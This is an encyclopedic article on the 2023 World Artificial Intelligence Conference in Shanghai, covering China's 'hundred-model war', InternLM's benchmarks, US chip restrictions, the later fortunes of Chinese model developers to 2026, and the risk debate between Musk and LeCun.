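# The 2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai

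## What the conference was and why 2023 was different

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a yearly congress and trade fair in Shanghai, which the city launched in 2018. Its sixth edition ran from 6 to 8 July 2023, seven months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Companies use the exhibition to show products and find buyers, while scientists, executives and officials speak at the forums. The Chinese state is closely involved. At a briefing on 29 June, the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) named itself and seven national bodies as sponsors: the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; the ministries for industry and for science; the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC); the national academies of sciences and of engineering; and the China Association for Science and Technology. The CAC, which regulates the internet,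 was then finishing China's rules for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code.

The theme, "Intelligent Connectivity, Generating Future", repeated the first half of the 2019 theme, "Intelligent Connectivity, Infinite Possibilities" (Zhu, *WAIC 2020 to be held in Shanghai in July*). The speeches took place at the World Expo Center and the main exhibition at the nearby World Expo Exhibition and Convention Center, both in the Pudong district. According to the opening-day preview by 徐 (2023), *科技之光点亮世界人工智能大会*, Zhangjiang, also in Pudong, had displays on the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), the West Bund in Xuhui district had AI and art, and Minhang had robots. The metaverse had been the main topic a year earlier, but in 2023 large models replaced it and it became a side attraction.

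### Large models and their vocabulary

"Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for a neural network trained on very large amounts of data that can do many different tasks. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are its parameters. To train a language model, developers have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, then compare the prediction with the actual token and adjust the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Tokens are the unit for measuring both training text and context length, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. If a contract is longer than the context length, the model can't process it all at once.

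Developers used to build a small model for each task. Each model learned from examples labelled by hand and was useless for anything else. *“百模大战”抢滩智慧未来* (郜, 2023), a feature published in a Shanghai newspaper on the eve of the conference, dates the move away from this approach to around the time of the first WAIC. Google researchers had introduced self-attention, a method by which a network learns which words matter most to the meaning of a sentence. Developers could now train a model on unlabelled text from the web and adapt it to a new task with fairly little extra work. A large model adapted to one industry with that industry's data is called an industry model.

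Parameter count is a rough measure of a model's size. The Chinese statistics of 2023 include models with at least one billion parameters, a low threshold given that some models already had more than a trillion, according to The Decoder. Size also doesn't determine quality. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told 郜 that speed, cost, energy use and ease of use should count as well.

Some developers let anyone download a model's trained parameters, also called weights. Users can then run and modify this "open-weight" model without going through the developer. People often call such models "open source", though strictly that term requires the code as well.

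Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. No such system existed in July 2023, but the term appeared throughout the conference, and one of the two themed exhibitions was titled "Towards General Artificial Intelligence". Elon Musk, who spoke at the opening, meant something stronger than the usual definition.

### From ChatGPT to the hundred-model war

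OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million active users. In 郜's account, it spread because ordinary people could try it and found it better than they expected AI to be. OpenAI did not offer it in China, so a Chinese company that built something comparable would not have to compete with it at home.

The Chinese press soon called the rush that followed the "hundred-model war" (百模大战). Colville's *Hundred Model War*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of political language, identifies one of the earliest printed uses in March 2023, on a podcast where an unnamed entrepreneur argued that China needed its own large model and that competition would leave a few strong ones. The phrase reminds some Chinese readers of the Hundred Regiments Offensive, a communist campaign against the Japanese army in 1940. 郜 instead compared the rush to the "thousand-group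 war" among group-buying websites in the early years of the mobile internet, which few of them survived.

The main releases before the conference came within about three months. In March a Tsinghua University group released ChatGLM-6B, the open version of a larger bilingual model, according to the AI timeline kept by MERICS, a German research institute on China. Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March. Alibaba began testing Tongyi Qianwen with business customers on 7 April. The computer-vision company SenseTime released its SenseNova models on 10 April, and Alibaba Cloud (2023) formally announced Tongyi Qianwen the next day. The speech-recognition company iFlytek released Spark on 6 May and, as the Global Times reported, an improved version on 9 June. The Shanghai AI Laboratory chose the first day of the national college entrance examination, in early June,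 to release InternLM, which it had tested on past papers from the exam. On 28 June ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched a platform for businesses to use models.

Most reporters used a count by the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a body under the science ministry. The institute counted 79 large models with more than one billion parameters each as of 28 May 2023. *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (Cheng, 2023) adds that the institute classed half of them as open source, by which it meant freely available.

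Many of China's large language models predate ChatGPT. In *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020*, Li and Baptista give two models for 2020, 30 for 2021, 28 for 2022 and 19 for the first months of 2023, so three quarters of the 79 came out before 2023. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, an English-language review, examined a sample of 26 large Chinese models and found government, industry and universities working together on them. WAIC itself gave its top prize in 2022 to Zidong Taichu, a large model that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei had built to handle text, images and sound. Few people outside the field noticed this work until after ChatGPT, when companies that had never planned a large model decided they needed one.

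A later count also suggests a sudden surge. Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) cites the consultancy CCID for some 130 language models between 2019 and July 2023, 64 of them in the last seven months. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 19 and 64, and CCID probably used a looser definition. The figure of 79 is the better estimate for when WAIC opened, because its threshold is known.

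### Plans, results and records

Many of the numbers in circulation about WAIC 2023 are advance figures from the city government's briefing on 29 June, a week before the conference. The city announced 1,400 confirmed guests, over 400 exhibitors, 50,000 square metres of exhibition space and more than 30 large models. *WAIC closes with milestone project signings* (Zhu, 2023), published on the closing day, reports the results: more than 1,400 speakers and invited guests at 133 forums, more than 400 exhibitors on 50,000 square metres, more than 30 large models on display, and 177,000 visitors by 3 p.m. on Saturday 8 July.

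The organisers supplied both the plan and the results, so their almost perfect match is less reassuring than it looks. Bu (2023) independently checked the number of models by walking the hall for the research firm EqualOcean, and in *WAIC 2023* listed 29 exhibitors that had released models of more than one billion parameters, including Baidu, Huawei, two telephone companies and many small software firms. The figure of "about 30" is therefore sound. The state broadcaster's reporters, 杨 and 白 (2023), wrote in *2023世界人工智能大会闭幕 32个重大产业签约总额达288亿元* that the conference "released" some 30 models, but Zhu's word, "displayed", is safer because several of the best known had been public since the spring.

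At the closing ceremony, the organisers announced 32 projects worth 28.8 billion yuan (about $4 billion). They also said 210 firms intended to make purchases worth 11 billion yuan, though none had yet paid.

Xie, Shen and Huang (2023), in *China's AI industry achieves fruitful outcomes*, written for the People's Daily, called every headline figure from the 2023 conference a record, including the 177,000 visits. They were right about floor space and exhibitors, which exceeded all the earlier figures in the conference's report on its 2021 edition (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2021). But by the numbers the city gave out at the time, the visitor figure was not a record, since Zhu reported 240,000 attendees for 2019. The early counts are uncertain, though. Zhu gives 170,000 people for the first conference in 2018, while Yuan (2025), in *WORLD-CLASS PLATFORM FOR AI COOPERATION AND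 EXCHANGE*, gives 72,000 "guests", and neither explains who was counted.

The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, the city department that prepares the conference, reported 30,000 people on site and 638 million online for the 2022 conference.

| Edition | Visitors on site | Online views | Exhibition space (m²) | Exhibitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 170,000 (Zhu) or 72,000 (Yuan) | no figure | 5,000 | 142 |
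| 2019 | 240,000 | no figure | 17,000 | 303 |
| 2020 | no figure | over 250 million | no figure | no figure |
| 2021 | 140,000 | 383 million | 40,000 | 324 |
| 2022 | 30,000 | 638 million | about half of 2023 (Bu) | about half of 2023 (Bu) |
| 2023 | 177,000 by 3 p.m. on the last day | 1.07 billion | 50,000 | over 400 |

The table also shows that WAIC was meeting in person before 2023, with 140,000 people in the halls in 2021. Only the 2020 edition was designed as an online event, a "cloud summit" in Yuan's words. The 2023 conference recovered from a single year of very low attendance, although it is commonly described as the return to meeting in person. Bu, for example, wrote that it had "resumed its normal pace after the pandemic". The jump from 30,000 visitors in 2022 to 177,000 in 2023 reflects how low 2022 was as much as it reflects interest in ChatGPT. The growth since then is easier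 to credit to AI itself. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports more than 400,000 on-site visitors for the 2026 edition.

### American chips and American sponsors

Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks, and the best ones came from the American company Nvidia. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. The rules covered Nvidia's two leading products, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections between chips, which Chinese buyers could still legally buy in the summer of 2023. Fortune (2023) described the Biden administration as increasingly eager to preserve and widen the American lead.

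For Chinese developers, this mostly meant higher costs and dependence on foreign chips. Two weeks before WAIC, 林 (2023) reported in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* that most training ran on A800s and H800s. Zhang Xin, co-founder of a computing company, told 林 that a training run on the scale of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, used a thousand chips for a month and cost over $12 million. Zhang added that prices had risen by more than a quarter in half a year, and that nobody had yet trained a large model on commercially available Chinese chips. Huawei gave a more positive account at WAIC. Bu reported from its stand, the biggest in the hall, that its Ascend chips and software supported more than 30 large models. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless "supported" covers running and adapting models as well as training them from scratch.

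The list of sponsors seemed to reflect the same quarrel between the two countries. In 2019 IBM, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were all "strategic partners", the top rank. In 2023 the only American sponsor was the phone-chip designer Qualcomm, one rank lower, according to Silicon UK's *US Firms Keep Low Profile At Shanghai AI Conference*. The top sponsors now included Alibaba, its financial affiliate Ant Group, Tencent, and two companies under US sanctions, Huawei and SenseTime. The South China Morning Post's *Global Impact* newsletter took Qualcomm's isolation as a sign of how strained the situation had become for American technology companies in China.

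That is a plausible reading, but it rests on timing. Silicon UK doesn't quote any of the three former sponsors on their reasons, and the pandemic came between the two editions. American companies also still took part. Quin, in *China’s biggest AI conference kicks off this week*, listed Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla as attending. Qualcomm showed its chips and won one of the conference's main awards, and Lisa Su, head of the American chipmaker AMD, spoke by video at the closing ceremony. OpenAI, the company others were trying to catch, was apparently absent. 徐 wrote on the opening morning that its team would take part, but Quin had reported that it would not, and Zhu's closing list of prominent companies does not include OpenAI.

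### What was in dispute

According to Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023), the opening ceremony on 6 July already included the three disagreements that ran through the next two days. The first was over what to build: general models to rival ChatGPT, industry models that a bank or a mine would pay for, or, as the computer scientist Andrew Yao urged, robots that see, hear and learn new skills for themselves. The second was over how dangerous the technology is. Musk told the audience that this was the most critical period for human civilisation, while Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, was much less alarmed. The third was over how to govern it. LeCun favoured open source, which he saw as the only way to make AI platforms safe and useful. The CAC, listed on the programme as a sponsor, published its own answer to this question a few days after the conference ended.

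## The developers' case: catch up, specialise and share models

郜 wrote that by the eve of the conference, everyone in the Chinese industry agreed that the country had to build its own large models. Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of iFlytek, told 郜 that this would require Chinese developers to work on a platform they controlled themselves, train in English as well as Chinese, and compare their models directly with foreign ones until they overtook them. According to Global Times' *30 large-language models on display at 2023 WAIC* (2023), iFlytek's senior vice-president Jiang Tao wanted to beat ChatGPT in Chinese and match it in English, possibly by the fourth quarter of that year.

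ChatGPT was an easier target than GPT-4, the stronger model OpenAI already had. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the Global Times that Chinese models still trailed GPT-4 in precision and breadth, though Wang thought they had an advantage in Chinese-language data. Catching up would also be expensive, and the executives at WAIC talked mostly about who would pay for it.

### General models or industry models

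Hu Houkun, Huawei's rotating chairman, borrowed an old saying about education: read ten thousand books and travel ten thousand miles. In Hu's version, a model "reads" when it learns from huge amounts of data and "travels" when a company puts it to work in a real industry. Huawei's example was a weather model trained on decades of meteorological records that could forecast a week of global weather in seconds. Xinmin Weekly (2023) reported that its forecasts were more accurate than those of the European weather centre, the strongest in the world. The example only partly supports Hu's point. Because the model learned from weather records, its success shows what specialised AI can do, but does not show what a bank gains by adapting a general language model.

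In Wen Hui Bao's *熬夜分析市场的事，就交给大模型吧* (2023), Tang Daosheng, who ran Tencent's cloud business, says that a general model can solve 70 to 80% of the problems across 100 scenarios, but may not fully meet a given company's need in one of them. He says that errors arise in the rest and cause chaos. He recommends that companies build their own models on top of an industry model, taking into account expertise, data security, regular updates and total cost.

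Tang cited no test for the 70 to 80% figure, and Tencent was selling customised models as the remedy, so the figure is best treated as a rough sales estimate. The reasoning behind it is still sound, because a bank that approves loans needs more accuracy than an advertising agency, which can use a model that gets four drafts in five right. But the figure describes the general models of mid-2023. If the next general model solves 95% of the problems, much of the market for customised models disappears.

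Baidu had a similar plan. Its chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, compared it to a chip foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Baidu would supply the computing power, data and big base model, and produce custom models through a standard, automated process.

Wen Hui Bao's reporters sorted the speakers into those who believed that ChatGPT might have opened a way to AGI and those who thought such talk premature and wanted to see AI prove useful in particular jobs. Most speakers on the first day belonged to the second group, and LeCun went furthest, arguing that all intelligence is specialised. In the first group, the Tsinghua professor Tang Jie wanted a single unified model for images, text and sound, which each industry could then divide up for its own purposes.

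The best argument for strong general models is that an industry model inherits the reasoning ability and the mistakes of the model it is built on, so a company that neglects the base ends up with a mediocre specialised model. Even Mei Tao, a foreign fellow of the Canadian Academy of Engineering who doubted that one model could suit every trade, advised companies to train on a shared base. In *SenseTime Upgrades the “SenseNova” Foundation Model Sets* (SenseTime, 2023), the company's chief executive, Xu Li, said it wanted both a more powerful general model and professional models for particular industries. The two camps therefore disagreed less about what to build than about what to fund next.

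### The launches

Most of the new products came from the second camp, or at least had its customers in mind.

| Product | Where and when | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SenseTime's SenseNova update | SenseTime's forum at WAIC, 7 July | Chat, images, digital humans and 3D scenes |
| Alibaba's Tongyi Wanxiang | WAIC | Makes images from Chinese or English prompts and changes the style of existing ones |
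| Tencent's model service, upgraded | WAIC | Custom models for financial risk control, interpreting and digital humans |
| Transwarp's Wuya | Transwarp's stand at WAIC | Answers questions about investment research and market events |
| Midu Wenxiu | WAIC | Corrects and polishes Chinese text |
| Kingsoft's WPS AI | WAIC | Drafts slides and trip itineraries |
| Huawei's Pangu 3.0 | Huawei's own developer conference, the same week | Models for government, finance, manufacturing, mining and weather |

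Pangu 3.0 is the clearest example of the industry approach, but Huawei did not launch it at WAIC. TMTPost's *From Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent to SenseTime, Chinese Tech Giants Fuels AI Race* (2023) describes Pangu's three layers. The bottom layer has five general models, for language, vision, mixed media, prediction and scientific computing, with 10 to 100 billion parameters. The middle layer has models for whole industries, and the top layer has models for single tasks, such as spotting foreign objects on a conveyor belt. Zhang Pingan, the head of Huawei Cloud, said Pangu couldn't compose poems but could do concrete work.

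Transwarp, a data-software company, gave the most detailed account of a single line of work. Zeng Chenguang, who ran its quantitative-finance business, had spent years in investment research and remembered the nightly review as the worst part of the job. Analysts stayed up sorting through the world's news, down to the effect of one tweet, and then wrote up what they found. Zeng's team, half finance people and half engineers, spent three years collecting specialist text so that Wuya could take over this work. Transwarp did not publish a test of how well Wuya did it.

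Many of the other claims are equally hard to check. Wang Haifeng said Baidu's Ernie 3.5 was 50% better than its predecessor, trained twice as fast and answered 30 times as fast, but "50% better" means little without a named test. The Global Times did cite a test of Ernie Bot, in which the China Academy of Industrial Internet ranked it above GPT-3.5 and first among Chinese models. Shanghai Daily's *New and advanced AI tech debuted at WAIC, with diverse applications* (2023) reported Midu's claim to beat ChatGPT at correcting Chinese spelling and grammar. SenseTime enlarged its image generator, SenseMirage, from one billion parameters to seven billion and offered versions of its chat model small enough for phones.

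### InternLM

InternLM deserves more attention than the rest because its developers published a technical report. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and SenseTime developed it with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Tsinghua University had joined them by July.

*InternLM* (InternLM Team, 2023) describes a model with 104 billion parameters, trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of text. Three quarters of that text came from the web, 7.6% was code, and about 13% came from encyclopedias, books and academic papers. The team's training system processed 203.6 tokens per second on each of 1,024 chips. At that rate, one pass through the text takes about three months.

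A failed run of that length would be a disaster, so the team trained the model in phases, each with its own goal and mix of data. They tested the model after each phase, and if the results were disappointing, they could change the mix and continue instead of starting again. When they changed the mix, they made sure not to train the model on the same data twice. Afterwards they trained it on about five million example prompts and answers. They then built a second model to score answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and used its scores to adjust the first.

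The June report compares InternLM with OpenAI's models on four collections of exam questions:

| Test | InternLM | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, in English) | 67.2 | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| AGIEval (Chinese and American exams) | 49.2 | 42.9 | 56.4 |
| C-Eval (52 subjects, in Chinese) | 62.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| GAOKAO-Bench (China's college entrance exam) | 65.6 | 51.3 | no figure |

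InternLM's C-Eval score came from the benchmark's official server. The team ran the other three tests itself and took the scores for ChatGPT and GPT-4 from published papers, so the conditions may not have matched. Any difference matters most for the college entrance exam, because InternLM had its biggest lead there and it was the only one of the four tests on which the developers had their model write out its reasoning before answering.

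The averages also hide large differences between subjects. On the Chinese-language questions from the college entrance exam, InternLM scored 69.5 against GPT-4's 53.3. On the competition mathematics in AGIEval, it scored 4.5, against 26.4 for ChatGPT and 35.7 for GPT-4. In August SenseTime told investors that InternLM was the first Chinese base model to surpass GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. That claim is fair for exams in Chinese, but the two models were level in English, and InternLM was far behind in mathematics. Its developers were more modest than the company, reporting a "significant gap" to GPT-4, especially in complex reasoning and in reading long texts.

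They also ran a small experiment relevant to the argument between the two camps. The base model solved 28.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, while InternLM-code, a version given extra training on code, solved 45.7%. Specialising helped, at least on a task where a computer can check the answers.

The version shown at WAIC differed slightly from the one in the report. According to Xinmin Weekly, it had the same 104 billion parameters but was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens of text, and its context length was 8,000 tokens, up from 2,000 in the June model. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 62.9 to 73.2. The laboratory presented it on 6 July alongside LandMark, a 3D model of 100 square kilometres of city in which users could move buildings or change the season.

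Some English reports wrongly described InternLM as a trillion-parameter model. *WAIC shines spotlight on West Bund as AI highland* (Shine, 2023), for instance, described it as processing "contexts at a trillion-parameter scale". The Chinese announcements give the figure as 千亿, which is a hundred billion, while a trillion is 万亿. The reporters may also have confused parameters with tokens, since InternLM was trained on more than a trillion tokens.

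### What the laboratory gave away

The InternLM developers complained in their report that OpenAI and Google had become more secretive, while models that anyone could download remained much weaker. On 6 July the laboratory released what it called a full chain of open-source tools for building and using large models, along with a small version of InternLM.

This small version, InternLM-7B, had seven billion parameters and came as a base model and a chat model. According to the InternLM model card, the code was under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it. Researchers could use the weights freely, and companies could use them commercially at no charge once they had applied for permission. The laboratory used OpenCompass, an open-source evaluation tool, to compare the model with others of about the same size. InternLM-7B scored 51.0 on MMLU, against 46.0 for Tsinghua's ChatGLM2-6B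 and 35.2 for Meta's LLaMA-7B.

The laboratory did not release the 104-billion-parameter model that had made headlines. It had good commercial reasons, but outsiders could not rerun the comparison with ChatGPT on their own copy. People who downloaded InternLM in July 2023 got a good small model, but the June scores did not apply to it.

Some developers wanted to share data too. 郜 listed a large-model training-data alliance (大模型语料数据联盟) among the projects that the organisers planned to launch during the conference. The large share of InternLM's text that came from the open web suggests that the need was real. Transwarp's founder, Sun Yuanhao, told Wen Hui Bao that AI was shortest of data that records how people interpret a news event or solve a hard mathematics problem. Crawling more web pages supplies little data of this kind.

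### Which entrants lasted

The developers were catching up faster than the sceptics expected, though not always with the models shown at the conference. On 20 September 2023 the laboratory released a version of InternLM with 20 billion parameters, and ModelScope (2023), Alibaba's site for sharing models, offered it free for commercial use. InternLM2 followed on 17 January 2024. *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM* (Liu, 2024) reports that it could take in up to 300,000 Chinese characters at once. According to the InternLM project's release notes, its open 20-billion-parameter chat model could match or surpass ChatGPT in some evaluations. Six months earlier, the laboratory had made that claim only for a closed model five times as large. Lin Dahua, one of its leading scientists, told Liu that everyone had been chasing GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in 2023, and expected their aims to diverge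 from then on.

In May 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered its V2 model at about a hundredth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, as Huxiu's *AI大模型进入“无限战争”* (2026) recounts. Alibaba cut one of its prices by 97%, and Baidu and Tencent made some models free. These low prices left companies with average general models almost nothing they could charge for.

Many companies left the market. *AI六小虎的分水岭* (凌霄, 2026) follows six start-ups that investors once saw as candidates to become a Chinese OpenAI. Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot concentrated on open models and on agents, which carry out tasks on their own, while StepFun concentrated on models that combine text, images and sound. Baichuan moved most of its resources into medicine, and 01.AI moved most of its own into agents for businesses. Zhipu's shares had risen about 835% by early August, but its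 adjusted loss in 2025 was 3.18 billion yuan, on revenue of 724 million.

凌霄 insists that Baichuan and 01.AI were not giving up when they turned to particular industries, because a hospital pays for more reliable diagnoses, not for more parameters, and Tang Daosheng would have agreed. But 凌霄 also writes that the two companies no longer had to compete with the giants at burning money, which comes close to conceding that they could not afford to compete on general-purpose models.

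In *大模型的钱都被谁赚走了？*, 张博 (2026) finds that custom installation on clients' own servers was still the industry's largest source of income in October 2026, mainly from government bodies and big companies. That supports the 2023 view that the money lay in adapting models for individual customers. But the growth came from customers who pay by the token to use a general model over the internet. 张博 reports that custom installation brought in 73.7% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025. *AI大模型* (星空下的烤包子, 2026) reports that the online service brought in 86.5% in the first half of 2026. According to 张博, Zhipu doubled its prices for that service in the same half-year, and usage still grew fortyfold. Customers will evidently pay more for a better general model, and Tang's missing 20% looks smaller than it did in 2023.

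The exhibition hall changed as well. *大模型的牌桌正在收敛，投资人的钱还在往哪儿涌？* (吕 and 刘, 2026) reports that WAIC 2026 had almost no boards comparing parameter counts, and that the exhibits included agents and robot arms driving screws. The application camp's view had prevailed in the exhibits, but the leading developers were still making their general models bigger. In the same month as the conference, Moonshot and Alibaba each announced a model with more than two trillion parameters.

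### Chinese open-weight models in late 2026

Yang Zhilin, one of the younger speakers on the opening day in 2023, asked whether AI could have something like a collective memory, since a model forgot everything as soon as a conversation ended. Wen Hui Bao introduced Yang as an assistant professor at Tsinghua. Yang is also the founder of Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in about a million tokens at once. In 2023, InternLM's developers were proud of 8,000. A long context removes part of the problem, but it is not the lasting memory that Yang described.

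On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on one widely used index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives it 337 points, against 368 for the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models. Liu Qingfeng's target in 2023 was to overtake foreign models. By this measure, Chinese developers have overtaken foreign open-weight models but are about three months behind the best closed models.

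Other measures are less favourable. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. The analysis covers open models in general, not only Chinese ones. On Agent Arena, which scores models using more than 17,500 real working sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open models but only thirteenth overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

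Sharing has nevertheless won Chinese models many users. 吕 and 刘 cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. By July 2026, Chinese models had been ahead of American ones there for 11 weeks, and the share of American companies building applications on Chinese models had risen from 4.5% to 46% within a year. OpenRouter's customers choose freely between models and care about price, so they are more likely than most to pick a cheap Chinese one.

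Moonshot also went further than the Shanghai laboratory had in 2023 by publishing the weights of its flagship model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, under its own licence. Few people can run it, because the files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is too much for an ordinary computer. InternLM-7B needed about 14 gigabytes and ran on a single good graphics card.

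## How dangerous is advanced AI? Musk, LeCun and Zhang Bo

While developers at WAIC competed to build stronger models, three of the best-known speakers raised different fears about AI. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, warned of machines more capable than people. Yann LeCun of Meta was more afraid that a few companies would control the technology. Zhang Bo, honorary dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was annoyed that a chatbot kept getting the words of a song wrong, and thought the mistake revealed a basic flaw.

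### Musk's eight-minute video

Musk appeared at the opening ceremony in an eight-minute video (Qu and Cao, 2023, *Elon Musk says he has faith in China’s ability to develop AI*). He first argued that digital computing was growing explosively, so the ratio of machine to human computing rose every year. According to Wen Hui Bao, he concluded that human intelligence would make up a shrinking share of all the thinking done on Earth.

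This step equates computing power with thought. Chips need software to produce intelligence, and Musk gave no argument that anyone would write it. In mid-2023 he hardly needed one, since his audience had spent half a year watching language models improve as developers used more chips.

Musk also expected robots to outnumber people one day, perhaps by a wide margin. Prakash (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says that A.I. ‘humanoid robots’ will eventually outnumber people* that he had made the same forecast in March. Tesla was developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, for dull or dangerous work. Musk said that with enough such robots, people could have whatever they wanted, but that "we need to be careful" that the change benefited humanity.

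Musk treated self-driving cars as the limited and mostly harmless kind of AI. According to Wen Hui Bao, he said people drive an ordinary car for 10 to 12 hours a week, while a self-driving car could work for 50 or 60. TMTPost's *Musk Says Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Tech Available By Yearend* (2023) gives 168 hours for the self-driving car, but that is every hour in the week, so Wen Hui Bao's figure is more likely to be right.

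Musk viewed AGI differently. He used the term to mean a computer intelligence smarter than all humans in every field, and imagined it running on tens of thousands, hundreds of thousands or even millions of advanced computers. He said such a "superintelligence" could bring a very good future but could also do great harm because it would be more capable than people, so it needed regulatory oversight. Neither Wen Hui Bao nor TMTPost reports any proposal from Musk about who should oversee it or when oversight should start.

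Musk guessed that Tesla would reach level four or five self-driving, at which a car needs little or no human help, "later this year". He admitted that his earlier forecasts had been wrong but said Tesla was closer than ever, according to The Malaysian Insight's *Musk predicts Tesla self-driving cars ‘later this year’* (2023). This forecast was wrong too. At the end of 2023 Tesla's system still needed a driver watching the road, and in 2024 the company added "Supervised" to the system's name. The failure is a good reason to distrust Musk's dates, but it isn't much evidence against his warning about AI, which had no date.

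### Which words belong to Shanghai

Musk made his best-known remarks about AI and civilisation in other speeches. In February 2023 he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that "one of the biggest risks to the future of civilization is AI" (Redian News, *震惊!马斯克2023年世界政府峰会专访*, 2023). *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023), which covers a closed US Senate meeting on 13 September, also includes the phrase "risks to civilization", citing a person in the room.

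The reports from Shanghai are milder. Qu and Cao quote Musk calling the growth in robots "a very profound change". The two Chinese accounts differ slightly on what he said about the growth of machine computing. Wen Hui Bao quotes him as saying that humanity was in one of its most profound periods of change, while Huanqiu paraphrases him as calling this the most critical period for human civilisation. Wen Hui Bao's wording is safer because it is a direct quotation, though translated, and is closer to the English that Qu and Cao recorded. None of these accounts has Musk telling the Shanghai audience that AI might destroy civilisation.

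In Washington in September, Musk made nearly the same argument as he had in July. He said that self-driving cars were no cause for worry and that the danger came from what he called deeper AI, running in data centres big enough to see from space.

Musk had a lot to gain from good relations with China. Tesla made cars in Shanghai, had announced a second large factory there in April, and sold cars in China, the world's biggest market for electric vehicles. He had met the foreign minister, Qin Gang, in May. In the video he said China would be "great at anything it puts its mind into", including AI, but did not mention the American chip restrictions that were making this harder.

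Musk's business interests probably explain his praise, but they explain his warning less well, because he said similar things in Dubai and Washington. He had also signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, as Fox Business' *Musk predicts China’s AI capabilities will be strong, reports say* (2023) notes.

On 12 July, six days after the speech, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. According to DW's *马斯克：xAI将与推特、特斯拉密切合作* (2023), he wanted it to build a "good AGI" as an alternative to those of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and said he had recently stressed to senior Chinese officials the importance of regulating AI. xAI joined the companies trying to build the technology he had warned about. Someone who believes that AGI is coming anyway can sincerely prefer to build it himself, but Musk now also had a commercial interest in how governments regulated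 his competitors.

### LeCun's case for open source

LeCun also spoke by video, in a conversation with Yu Kai, the founder of Horizon Robotics. He proposed addressing the danger of powerful AI with a different design, in which systems pursue explicit goals. Some of those goals would act as guardrails, requiring a system to be honest, submit to humans, and not deceive or dominate them. He advised caution with goals that make a system curious. Wen Hui Bao quotes him calling the design of safe goals a hard engineering challenge.

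LeCun's idea of writing "do not dominate humans" into a machine suggests he thought a machine might otherwise do so, which concedes more to Musk than LeCun's reputation would suggest. The two men disagreed about how soon this would matter and whether engineers could be left to deal with it. LeCun said he completely disagreed with people who wanted strict regulation because they feared what AI might do.

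In Wen Hui Bao's text, LeCun also says that the best way to reach human-level AI is to build bigger language models of the ChatGPT type. This is probably a mistranslation, because a month earlier in Beijing he had said that AI systems still could not reason and plan as people and animals do (Synced, 2023). In November he told a symposium in Hong Kong that human-level AI would take years or decades and that robots would not take over the world (HKUST, 2023). If he was right that today's methods lack something essential, Musk's figures on computing power are little help in predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

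LeCun saw open source as the only way, in the long run, to make AI platforms safe, good and useful. He expected people to access the whole digital world through AI assistants, which would become the store of all human knowledge. If a few companies owned the assistants, they would control what everyone else could learn, so he argued that the systems had to draw on many sources.

This argument is strong against monopoly but weak on dangerous machines, because anyone who can download a model's weights can also train the guardrails out of it, and the developer can't recall the copies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University raised the problem at a forum in Hong Kong in December 2023. According to Concordia AI's (2023) summary of the talk, the most capable models may not be suitable for open release, and neither full openness nor full secrecy guarantees safety. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face,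 a company that hosts open models, defended openness at WAIC in 2024 on the grounds that it lets outside scientists review a model and improve the data behind it.

LeCun correctly predicted that there would be many more open models. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Open-Source AI* (2025) found that the best of them were quickly catching up with closed models. Their progress makes the safety question harder than it was in July 2023, when the small models that people could download were too weak to do much damage. The university's report describes an increasingly fierce dispute over the value and risks of open-source AI, and even over what the term means.

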